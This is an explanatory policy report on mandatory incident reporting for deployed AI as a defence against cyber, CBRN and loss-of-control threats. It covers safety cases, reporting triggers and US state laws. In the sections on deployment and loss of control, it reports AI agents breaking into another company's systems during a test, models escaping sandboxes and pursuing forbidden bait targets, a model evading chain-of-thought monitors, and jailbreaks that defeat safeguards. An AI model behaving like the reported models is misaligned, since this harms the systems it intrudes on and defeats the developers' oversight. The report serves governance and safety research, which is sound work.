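# Mandatory incident reporting for deployed AI systems as a protection against national security threats

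## What is AI incident reporting, and which threats to national security is it meant to counter?

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a designated body, usually part of a government, when an artificial intelligence system has caused or nearly caused harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such reporting systems, but they are new in AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted a legal duty to report incidents with general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws.

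Incident reporting can serve many purposes, including consumer protection and civil rights. A narrower kind of regime addresses only threats to national security. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes one for the United States, focused on events that could kill thousands of people within a short time.

People often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes the three in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and it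 depends on trust. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has published the definitions that come closest to an international standard. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give them in full. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

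- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* distinguishes the actual harm of an incident from the potential harm of a hazard.

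Wei and Heim instead define a hazard as a condition of the system, such as a flaw, and an incident as an event. They divide incidents into harm events, which did damage, and near misses, which could have done damage but did not.

If a developer leaves a hospital's password where an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) can find it, that is a hazard. If the agent tries the password and fails only because the hospital changed it the day before, that is a near miss. If the agent gets in and disables the hospital's computers, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim would call the failed attempt an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is only a hazard. A law that required reports only of incidents, as the OECD defines them, would therefore leave out near misses.

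Leaving out near misses would be a serious omission for national security. A regulator of ordinary products can learn from many small harms, but one worried about mass casualties may see no harm at all until the first catastrophe, so it has to learn mostly from near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, and warns that broad reporting triggers produce so many reports that important ones are overlooked. The worry about volume is reasonable, though the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to do the reporting.

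### Deployment and what falls outside it

Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it, whether to everyone or to a vetted few. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of a single model. Fable is public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Training a model, testing it, and letting the company's own staff work with it (internal use) do not count as deployment.

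Ortega limits his proposal to public deployment, though he allows that the same method could extend to internal use. Later events give reason to question that limit. In 2026 AI agents running a cybersecurity test for OpenAI, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written in preparation for the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, accepts that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

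Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its known and context-dependent forms are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If that is right, a reporting regime that covers only deployment leaves out internal use, the likelier source of one of the three threats. Such a regime is much better suited to misuse by outsiders, because most outsiders can reach a model only after someone has deployed it.

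### Two choices for a legislator

A legislator has to decide whether controls apply before or after a model's release, and whether they are mandatory or voluntary for the developer. These two independent choices give four combinations.

| | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory | A public authority must permit the model before the developer may release it. | The developer may release the model, but must report incidents to a government body. |
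| Voluntary | The developer tests the model, or invites others to, and decides alone. | Anyone may report an incident to a database. Nobody has to. |

Voluntary testing before release and voluntary incident reporting after it both already exist. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, as did the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design. After release, the AI Incident Database and two similar projects collect reports from the public. Wei and Heim found that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. They also found that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that the companies that know most participate little.

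A mandatory post-deployment regime belongs in the upper right cell of the table. A country can combine it with a measure from another cell. Ortega, for example, would also require the developer to write a safety argument before release, but the developer would not need anyone's permission to release the system.

### The three threats

The proposals largely address the same threats. Ortega lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement covers offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

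Ortega wrote in March 2025 that publicly deployed systems "do not appear to pose much danger". He was concerned about the trend, because OpenAI's rating for cyber and CBRN risk had risen from "low" to "medium" within months, between one leading system and another. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described risks that were once hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns". The evidence for this differs considerably between threats.

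#### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

An attacker could use a model to find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid or a hospital, and then write code that exploits them. Ortega points out that such an attack could bring down a power grid within hours.

The victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack, and any government agency that comes to help, sees only its effects, such as strange traffic or machines that stop working. The developer can see which account gave the instructions, what the user asked for and which commands the model ran. It can also see attempts that fail, including those stopped inside its own systems, which leave no victim to alert the police. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance.

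On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

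Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

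These results show what the model can do with its restrictions loosened. The version most customers get refuses much of this work, but not all of it. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve for other layers of defence to stop. The trials OpenAI describes also concern browsers and operating systems, while an attack on a power grid would involve different equipment and obstacles.

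Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results that accompanies the model, is more reserved and reports no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Mythos 5.2, the successor to Opus 5.5 in cyber work, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. Finding flaws also helps defenders, and Mozilla has used the Claude models all year to repair its Firefox browser. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different models against different thresholds, so a government cannot compare their ratings directly. The picture from March 2025 is out of date, at least on capability.

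#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

With biological weapons, the fear is that a model will supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. Developers' information is most valuable for this threat because there may be little other early evidence. A cyberattack leaves traces on computers, but if someone asks a model how to grow or modify a pathogen, the government may learn nothing until that person orders materials or people fall ill. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". As that wording suggests, a developer may struggle to tell such use from legitimate research, because it sees the questions but not the laboratory.

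Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds Anthropic uses, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with extra biological safeguards.

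It is hard to judge how close Mythos 5.2 is to crossing the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model. Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's contributions. thezvi agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not clearly said what result would count as crossing it.

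A randomised trial of AI help in biology found no significant uplift, which is stronger evidence than participants' opinions of how much a model helped them. But the trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Opus 5.5, so it is weak evidence about current models. Anthropic considers the threat from known weapons serious enough to build safeguards against it, though no controlled trial has yet shown that a current model enables a novice to make a working weapon.

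#### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set, and they cannot readily stop it. Ortega called it the more speculative threat. In his account, a misaligned system would do harm through a cyberattack or a biological weapon that no human had ordered, so loss of control differs from other threats more in its cause than in the damage it would do.

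To an outsider, a break-in by a runaway AI agent may look just like one by a criminal. The developer can tell them apart because it holds records of the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors every external use of Astra that involves the model operating software tools. This monitoring may become less reliable, however. The same document reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, is less likely to write anything incriminating there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

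In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Test results have meanwhile improved. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most of the problems could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than fifty escapes. OpenAI ran a comparable test that used forbidden targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

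How far such figures apply to real use is uncertain. Suspicion of being tested appeared in Mythos 5.2's output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The threat is no longer purely speculative, since agents have broken into a company's systems without anyone telling them to. However, there has been no loss of control on the scale that Ortega had in mind.

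### From detection to correction

For any of these threats, a reporting regime protects the public only if six things happen.

1. Detect: somebody notices the event, whether through the developer's monitoring, a user's complaint or a call from the victim.
2. Decide: the developer judges whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident.
3. Report: the developer notifies the government body, with whatever it knows by then.
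4. Contain: the developer, with the government's help if necessary, limits the damage, for instance by closing an account or withdrawing a feature.
5. Investigate: the developer or the government finds out why the event happened.
6. Correct: the developer removes the cause, and other developers with the same weakness do likewise.

In practice, the order is less strict. A developer would do harm by finishing its report before containing an attack, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that expect a finished investigation will produce premature and unreliable reports. Ortega's proposal addresses this by calling for prompt notice first and a search for causes later.

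A duty to report, on its own, compels only the third step. A developer that never detects an event has nothing to report, and the agency cannot tell it apart from a developer that had no incidents. The Forum cautions that a reporting mandate does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond, and it recommends that institutions also build up the staff and procedures to do so.

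## What would a regime designed for national security require?

Ortega proposes a law that covers how developers recognise incidents and how the government responds to them, as well as the duty to report. Before releasing a frontier AI system to the public, the developer must write a national security case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. If an event after release weakens a claim in the national security case, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates any containment. Once the immediate danger has passed, the agency may investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

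Ortega modelled his proposal on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, because he thinks the worst failures in those fields could be as deadly as those of frontier AI. He uses the British government's definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This exempts developers of weaker systems, but a developer would need to know how capable its rivals' models are to tell whether the law covers its own new model.

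### How a developer builds the case

A national security case is a safety case that covers only threats to national security. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer keeps it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to the same paper.

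Ortega takes his main illustration from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). *Safety case template for frontier AI* provides a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks, which holds that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The developer starts with a claim too broad to test and divides it until each part is specific enough to support with evidence.

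1. The system poses no unacceptable risk if released. The developer splits this claim by type of threat, such as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control.
2. It poses no unacceptable cyber risk, whether through conventional attacks or through new kinds of attack.
3. It cannot enable particular conventional attacks. Each "risk model" combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the developer claims that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
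4. It scores below a set mark on practice tasks that stand in for the real attack. The authors suggest "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared computer and retrieve a hidden string of text.
5. The test results show that it did score below the mark.

Two kinds of inference connect these steps. In a decomposition, the developer divides a claim into parts and must show that no part is missing. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the world with a claim about something measurable, and must show that the measurement is a good guide to the original claim. For example, a low score on practice tasks is reassuring only if the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list several reasons why a claim might fail, which they call "defeaters". Testers under commercial pressure might choose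 tasks at which the model does badly. A hostile state might hold a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the model further than the testers could.

This method does not work for new kinds of attack, because a developer may be unable to foresee what to test. For these, the template relies on evidence that the developer will monitor the system adequately after release, and has a written procedure for revising the case when monitoring reveals a new risk and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The paper acknowledges that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

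They also concede that the template treats every claim as simply true or false, when developers would hold claims with varying degrees of confidence. They suggest that showing a case is complete may be the core difficulty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and explicitly warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

Some models are now too capable for the inability argument. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, so it could not honestly claim that Astra is too weak to cause serious harm. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. A "control" argument is that safeguards prevent the system from doing the harm, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that the system could do the harm but consistently will not. Both depend on how the system behaves among real users, many of whom will try to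 break it. A developer that relies on either argument should therefore expect events after release to test its claims far more often than they would test a claim of inability.

### Which events the developer must report

Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim made in the national security case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and then finds the system coaching such a person through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is evidently false, so the developer has to report the event, even if the attack never succeeds. The developer need not report most of what users do with AI systems, because it has no bearing on any claim in the case.

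The obvious alternative is the OECD's wording. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or other grave harms. This wording covers near misses, but Ortega objects that it also covers too much, including breaches of intellectual property, though he accepts that a legislator could easily cut this. His more serious objection is that it gives the developer's staff no clear procedure for deciding whether an event qualifies. He imagines them learning that someone will use their system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. With no expert in cybersecurity or water systems on call, they may not know whether the attack could plausibly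 threaten national security.

This is a fair objection to using the OECD's wording as a legal trigger, but Perset and Aranda did not offer it as one. They wanted a shared vocabulary and deliberately left each country to decide which hazards to address. As a legal trigger, the wording also has a defect that Ortega does not mention. A blackout that engineers can repair within a week is arguably not "irreversible", so it would qualify only through the deaths or damage it might cause.

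Ortega's test lets the developer do much of the thinking in advance, when it has time and can consult experts. How much this helps depends on how specific the developer's claims are. The staff in the water plant example can decide within minutes if the developer has claimed that its system cannot strengthen attacks of this kind on public utilities. If the developer has claimed only that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, they have to decide whether this attack makes the risk unacceptable, which is almost the same question they would face under the OECD's wording. Ortega admits in a footnote that some decisions may remain difficult. The test is as mechanical as he says only for events that the developer foresaw, and a national security regime exists partly to deal with events that the developer did not foresee.

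#### How much weakening is enough?

The word "weakens" causes a separate problem, since Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be. On a natural reading, an event E weakens a claim C if the claim is less likely to be true once one knows of the event:

P(C | E) < P(C)

That sets a very low bar. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts to obtain help with a cyberattack. Every successful attempt is slight evidence against the claim, so every one is an incident. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's tests was well below 99%, so a developer in a similar position could have a great many successful attempts to report. The developer might instead wait for a pattern, but reasonable engineers could disagree about whether three successes in a sample of 100 attempts count as an incident. A system that stops exactly 99% of attempts would produce three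 or more successes in about 8% of such samples.

A low reporting threshold therefore risks the flood of reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that this would burden the authorities as well as the companies, particularly if officials have to review each report by hand.

Ortega's test may also cover events that nobody would ordinarily call incidents. If academics publish a method that defeats a common safeguard, they weaken the claims of every developer that relies on that safeguard, even before anyone misuses the method. A national security agency would probably want to know about the method, but it does not need every affected developer to report the same paper within 24 hours.

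*Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the same proposal from Apollo Research, where Ortega worked, defines an incident as a situation that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim in it. This test is stricter because a developer could lose some confidence in one claim without the whole argument failing.

The closest existing rule is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code explains in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the document when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses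 as examples of such grounds.

| Wording | What triggers it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perset and Aranda | The event could plausibly lead to a serious harm. | Nothing, unless a country builds a rule on the definition. |
| Ortega | The event weakens a claim in the national security case. | The developer notifies the agency within 24 hours. |
| Apollo Research | The event invalidates the safety case by weakening a claim. | The developer notifies the agency within 24 hours. |
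| European Commission | The developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification is materially undermined. | The developer updates its report within a reasonable time, and gives the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. |

The European version avoids large numbers of trivial reports, but it is slow and lets the company decide what to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a near miss reaches the AI Office fastest through such an update, not through the incident channel, and only after the developer has assessed whether it was material. That may be adequate for learning lessons, but it would be of little use against an attack on a power grid that could succeed within hours.

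UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, offers a more mechanical approach. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard requires manufacturers to monitor measurable indicators of whether a safety case still holds, and to act when an indicator crosses its limit. An AI developer could likewise commit to report whenever more than, say, 2% of sampled attempts get past its biological safeguards. It could then decide whether to report by comparing the measured rate with the limit. However, Ratiu and colleagues warn that people often don't state how an indicator contributes to safety, and they propose further indicators to check that the original ones work as expected. Indicators also cover only what somebody thought to measure. A sensible law would probably use them for routine cases and add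 Ortega's broader test for unfamiliar cases that require judgement.

Severe incidents could also go unreported. If a developer's safety case admits that determined experts will sometimes defeat its safeguards, the developer can argue that it need not report such an event because it had predicted it. An overconfident developer would have to report the same event. A legislator could close this gap by requiring developers to report any serious harm, regardless of what their safety cases predicted.

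### The 24-hour notice and containment

The developer would notify the agency immediately if possible, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. Ortega wants named contacts on both sides and a telephone line or monitored inbox that operates around the clock. The first notice would only need to describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the developer's response so far. He chose 24 hours as a compromise between the developer's need to consult experts and the agency's need to act. US rules in the industries he uses as models set similar limits.

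A statute would have to be clearer about when the 24 hours start. Ortega counts from the discovery that "an incident has occurred". A developer could read this as the moment its lawyers agree that the event qualifies, which would let it postpone the deadline by delaying that decision. Ortega appears to mean the discovery of the event itself, because he expects the developer to use some of the 24 hours to decide whether it qualifies.

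A single deadline is also rather blunt, since many of the incidents Ortega wants to capture are near misses that, as he says, need no containment. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests scaling the limit to severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. This would leave staff free for emergencies, but the developer would have to judge severity before it understood the event. The 24-hour limit could apply whenever the developer is unsure.

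Where an incident threatens immediate harm, the agency coordinates the response. After an attack on the power grid, it might bring together electricity companies and other agencies to restore supply. If someone used an AI system to make a biological weapon, the agency might help speed up vaccine production. Ortega's examples mostly limit the damage outside the developer. They do not include ordering a developer to take a model offline, although that may be the fastest way to stop an attack that depends on it.

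### The agency's two powers

Ortega would give the agency two powers for use after containment. One, the "intelligence-gathering authority", would let it demand what it needs for a root cause analysis. This includes the national security case, which would help the agency determine whether the developer had overlooked the threat or had foreseen it and failed to stop it. The agency could also demand extensive "black-box" access, to send the model inputs and study its outputs, and some "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. Ortega expects white-box access only to speed up the black-box work, because nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's internals why it produced a given output.

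Under the "security-strengthening authority", the agency could recommend changes to safety and security procedures, and the law would require developers to adopt them. This power is unusual because it extends to developers that had no incident. If one company's safeguard fails, others that use the same safeguard have the same weakness, and the agency may be the only body that knows about it. Ortega says that the changes should be proportionate to the threat, but does not say who would decide whether they are. The agency would not have to investigate every incident or issue recommendations after every investigation.

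The EU gives its regulator partly comparable powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement actions could begin on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Recalls go further than anything in Ortega's examples.

### A worked example: the electricity grid

Ortega illustrates the process with a hypothetical case of spear-phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people. A developer discovers that someone has used its system to prepare such an attack on electricity grid employees, presumably to bring the grid down. It studies the attacker's requests and consults its national security case, in which it had accepted that the system could help with a cyberattack but claimed that its safeguards would withstand jailbreaking (inputs written to make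 a model ignore its restrictions). The event is an incident because the attacker got past the safeguards, which weakens that claim.

Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency. It describes the attack, shares what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans, and says it has blocked the internet addresses linked to the attacker. The agency warns the grid's operators, confirms that the attack has not yet happened and helps protect employees against further messages. It also gives the attacker's details to the police.

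Twenty days after the report, with the danger contained, the agency begins a root cause analysis. The developer hands over the full record of the attacker's use of the system, including the model's chain of thought. Investigators find that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past Llama Guard, a small model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. They vary the inputs, observe how the model's output probabilities change, and use the changes to work out which parts of the jailbreak made it succeed.

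The developer had not considered spear-phishing in its national security case or tested for it, so the agency then orders it, and every other developer with the same omission, to amend their cases. The agency also uses what it has learned to create test inputs that would have got past Llama Guard, and requires developers to test their systems against these inputs before release.

In this example, a broad claim about safeguards covers an attack that the developer had not foreseen, which is the best argument for including broad claims. The police and the grid's operators also get information that only the developer had, early enough to use it.

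Other parts are less convincing. Ortega assumes that the developer discovers the attack. During the twenty days before the investigation, the agency doesn't warn other developers that use Llama Guard, though the same jailbreak might work against them. It could easily send them a short confidential alert on the first day. Ortega also concludes that the new rules prevent similar attacks. It would be safer to say that they make this jailbreak and close variants less useful, because attackers will look for others.

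It is also odd to call spear-phishing an unforeseen threat, since Goemans and colleagues listed it as a method of attack in 2024. An official who compared the developer's case with their template could have found the omission before release.

### What Ortega leaves out

Ortega acknowledges that his proposal is incomplete. He leaves out internal use and says little about open-weight models, suggesting only that whoever hosts one might report its incidents. Goemans and colleagues explain that such models are hard to fit into the scheme because nobody can effectively take one offline after release, so the developer has to anticipate more in the original case.

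He also sets aside whether a government agency would have the technical ability to do these investigations. In his example, officials search for new jailbreaks and use the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them well. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code expected the relevant obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They still wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. An agency with a much smaller staff could still take reports and warn a grid operator, but it would struggle to find out why a safeguard failed, and so to write good rules for everyone else.

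Ortega does not discuss what the public would learn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national reporting arrangements partly on whether authorities have published official records of how they received or handled particular incidents. A national security agency would have reasons to keep details secret, but unless it published at least summary figures, outsiders could not tell whether it had acted on the reports.

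### Does agency review bring back approval before release?

Ortega's test gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible in their national security cases. An incident is an event that weakens one of those claims, so a company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. With every report, the company also admits that its own argument for release was flawed in some respect, which its lawyers will be reluctant to put in writing. The EU's Code addresses a similar worry by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

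Ortega replies that the agency could review each case before release. It would check that the case is properly structured and includes at least broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". If someone then used the system to create and spread malware, that would weaken the claim, even if the developer had never mentioned malware.

This would stop a developer from avoiding the duty by staying silent. But it relies on the broad claims that make the reporting test hardest to apply mechanically, so the agency would also have to require specific ones. To know which specific claims are missing, its reviewers would have to understand what the model can do and who might misuse it, which means assessing the model as well as checking the document's structure.

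Ortega does not say what happens if the agency finds a case inadequate. If the developer may release the system anyway, the review is only advisory. The EU's Code comes close to this, because signatories decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable and give the AI Office their report by the time the model goes on the market. They may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim version and the Office considers that they are acting in good faith. If the agency can instead delay the release until the developer improves the case, the regime includes pre-deployment approval, even if the statute calls it something else.

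The veto would be stronger if the agency also decided how much risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case sets that level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition that requires the developer to show that its product stays within maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator. Under such a rule, a reviewer who is not persuaded by the evidence has in effect found that the product does not meet the legal standard. Such duties can also expand over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, and expects that regulators might later require a risk assessment before training begins, perhaps as a structured safety case.

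Even without a review, Ortega's proposal would lead to some control before release. In the grid example, the agency requires developers to run its new jailbreak tests before deployment, with the stated aim that systems with similar weaknesses "are not deployed publicly in the future". A developer whose system failed the tests could presumably not release it, much as if it had been denied a license. After a few years of incidents, a new model might face many such tests. The tests would still differ from licensing because each would follow from a past incident and no official would have to approve each model.

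A legislator who wants to keep the review from becoming a licence could limit it to a published checklist of threats and required claims, give the agency a fixed number of days to reply, and let the release go ahead if the agency misses the deadline. This would prevent empty cases with only a short delay, but the agency could not stop a developer that covered every item on the checklist and supported its claims with poor evidence.

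## Which laws already require AI developers to report incidents?

Outside China, four laws require developers of advanced AI to report incidents to a public authority: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The state laws are nearly identical and require reports only of deaths, injuries, catastrophes and a narrow kind of deception by a model. The AI Act requires reports of much smaller harms. None of the four laws uses Ortega's test, which ties reporting to the claims a developer made before release.

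California acted first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It is more limited than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act but rewrote it before it took effect, and the final version applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

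### Who must report in the three states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all require "frontier developers" to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by further training an older model. A company qualifies once it starts training such a model, so the duty can begin well before release.

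Frontier developers must report incidents regardless of their revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out for New York. But in all three states, only a "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report. A well-funded laboratory with a frontier model and no product to sell would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

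New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no express geographic limit and may reach developers based outside California.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Any of these events qualifies:

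- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

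"Catastrophic risk" has a definition of its own, which sets a minimum size and a type of conduct. The risk must be that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
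- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

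This wording treats biological weapons and cyberattacks very differently. If a terrorist uses a model's expert-level help to release a pathogen that kills 60 people, the developer must report it, even though a human was in charge throughout. But the developer would have to report 60 deaths from a terrorist using the model to shut down a power grid in winter only if the model attacked without meaningful human oversight or evaded someone's control. The definition therefore leaves out most hacking that a human directs, even though the California Legislature's findings named AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers that justified the law and said that such dangers come from malicious use as well as malfunction. This is a large gap for a law that might serve national security, because cyberattacks on critical infrastructure come first on Ortega's list of threats.

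A state's lawyers might try to close the gap with the possible but strained argument that a model which obeys a jailbreak has evaded its developer's control. The argument is strained because the user evades the developer's control, and the model does what the user wants.

The rule on model weights is also narrow. If a hostile intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, these laws do not require the developer to report the theft until someone dies or is injured as a result. The developer would rarely learn of such a link, because the thieves could run the model on their own computers, where the developer could not monitor it.

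SB 53's whistleblower rules contain a second, wider definition that readers can easily mistake for the main one. It covers thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage, and it extends to models below the frontier threshold. This definition helps determine which employees have protection, but it does not widen the duty to report.

### Deadlines

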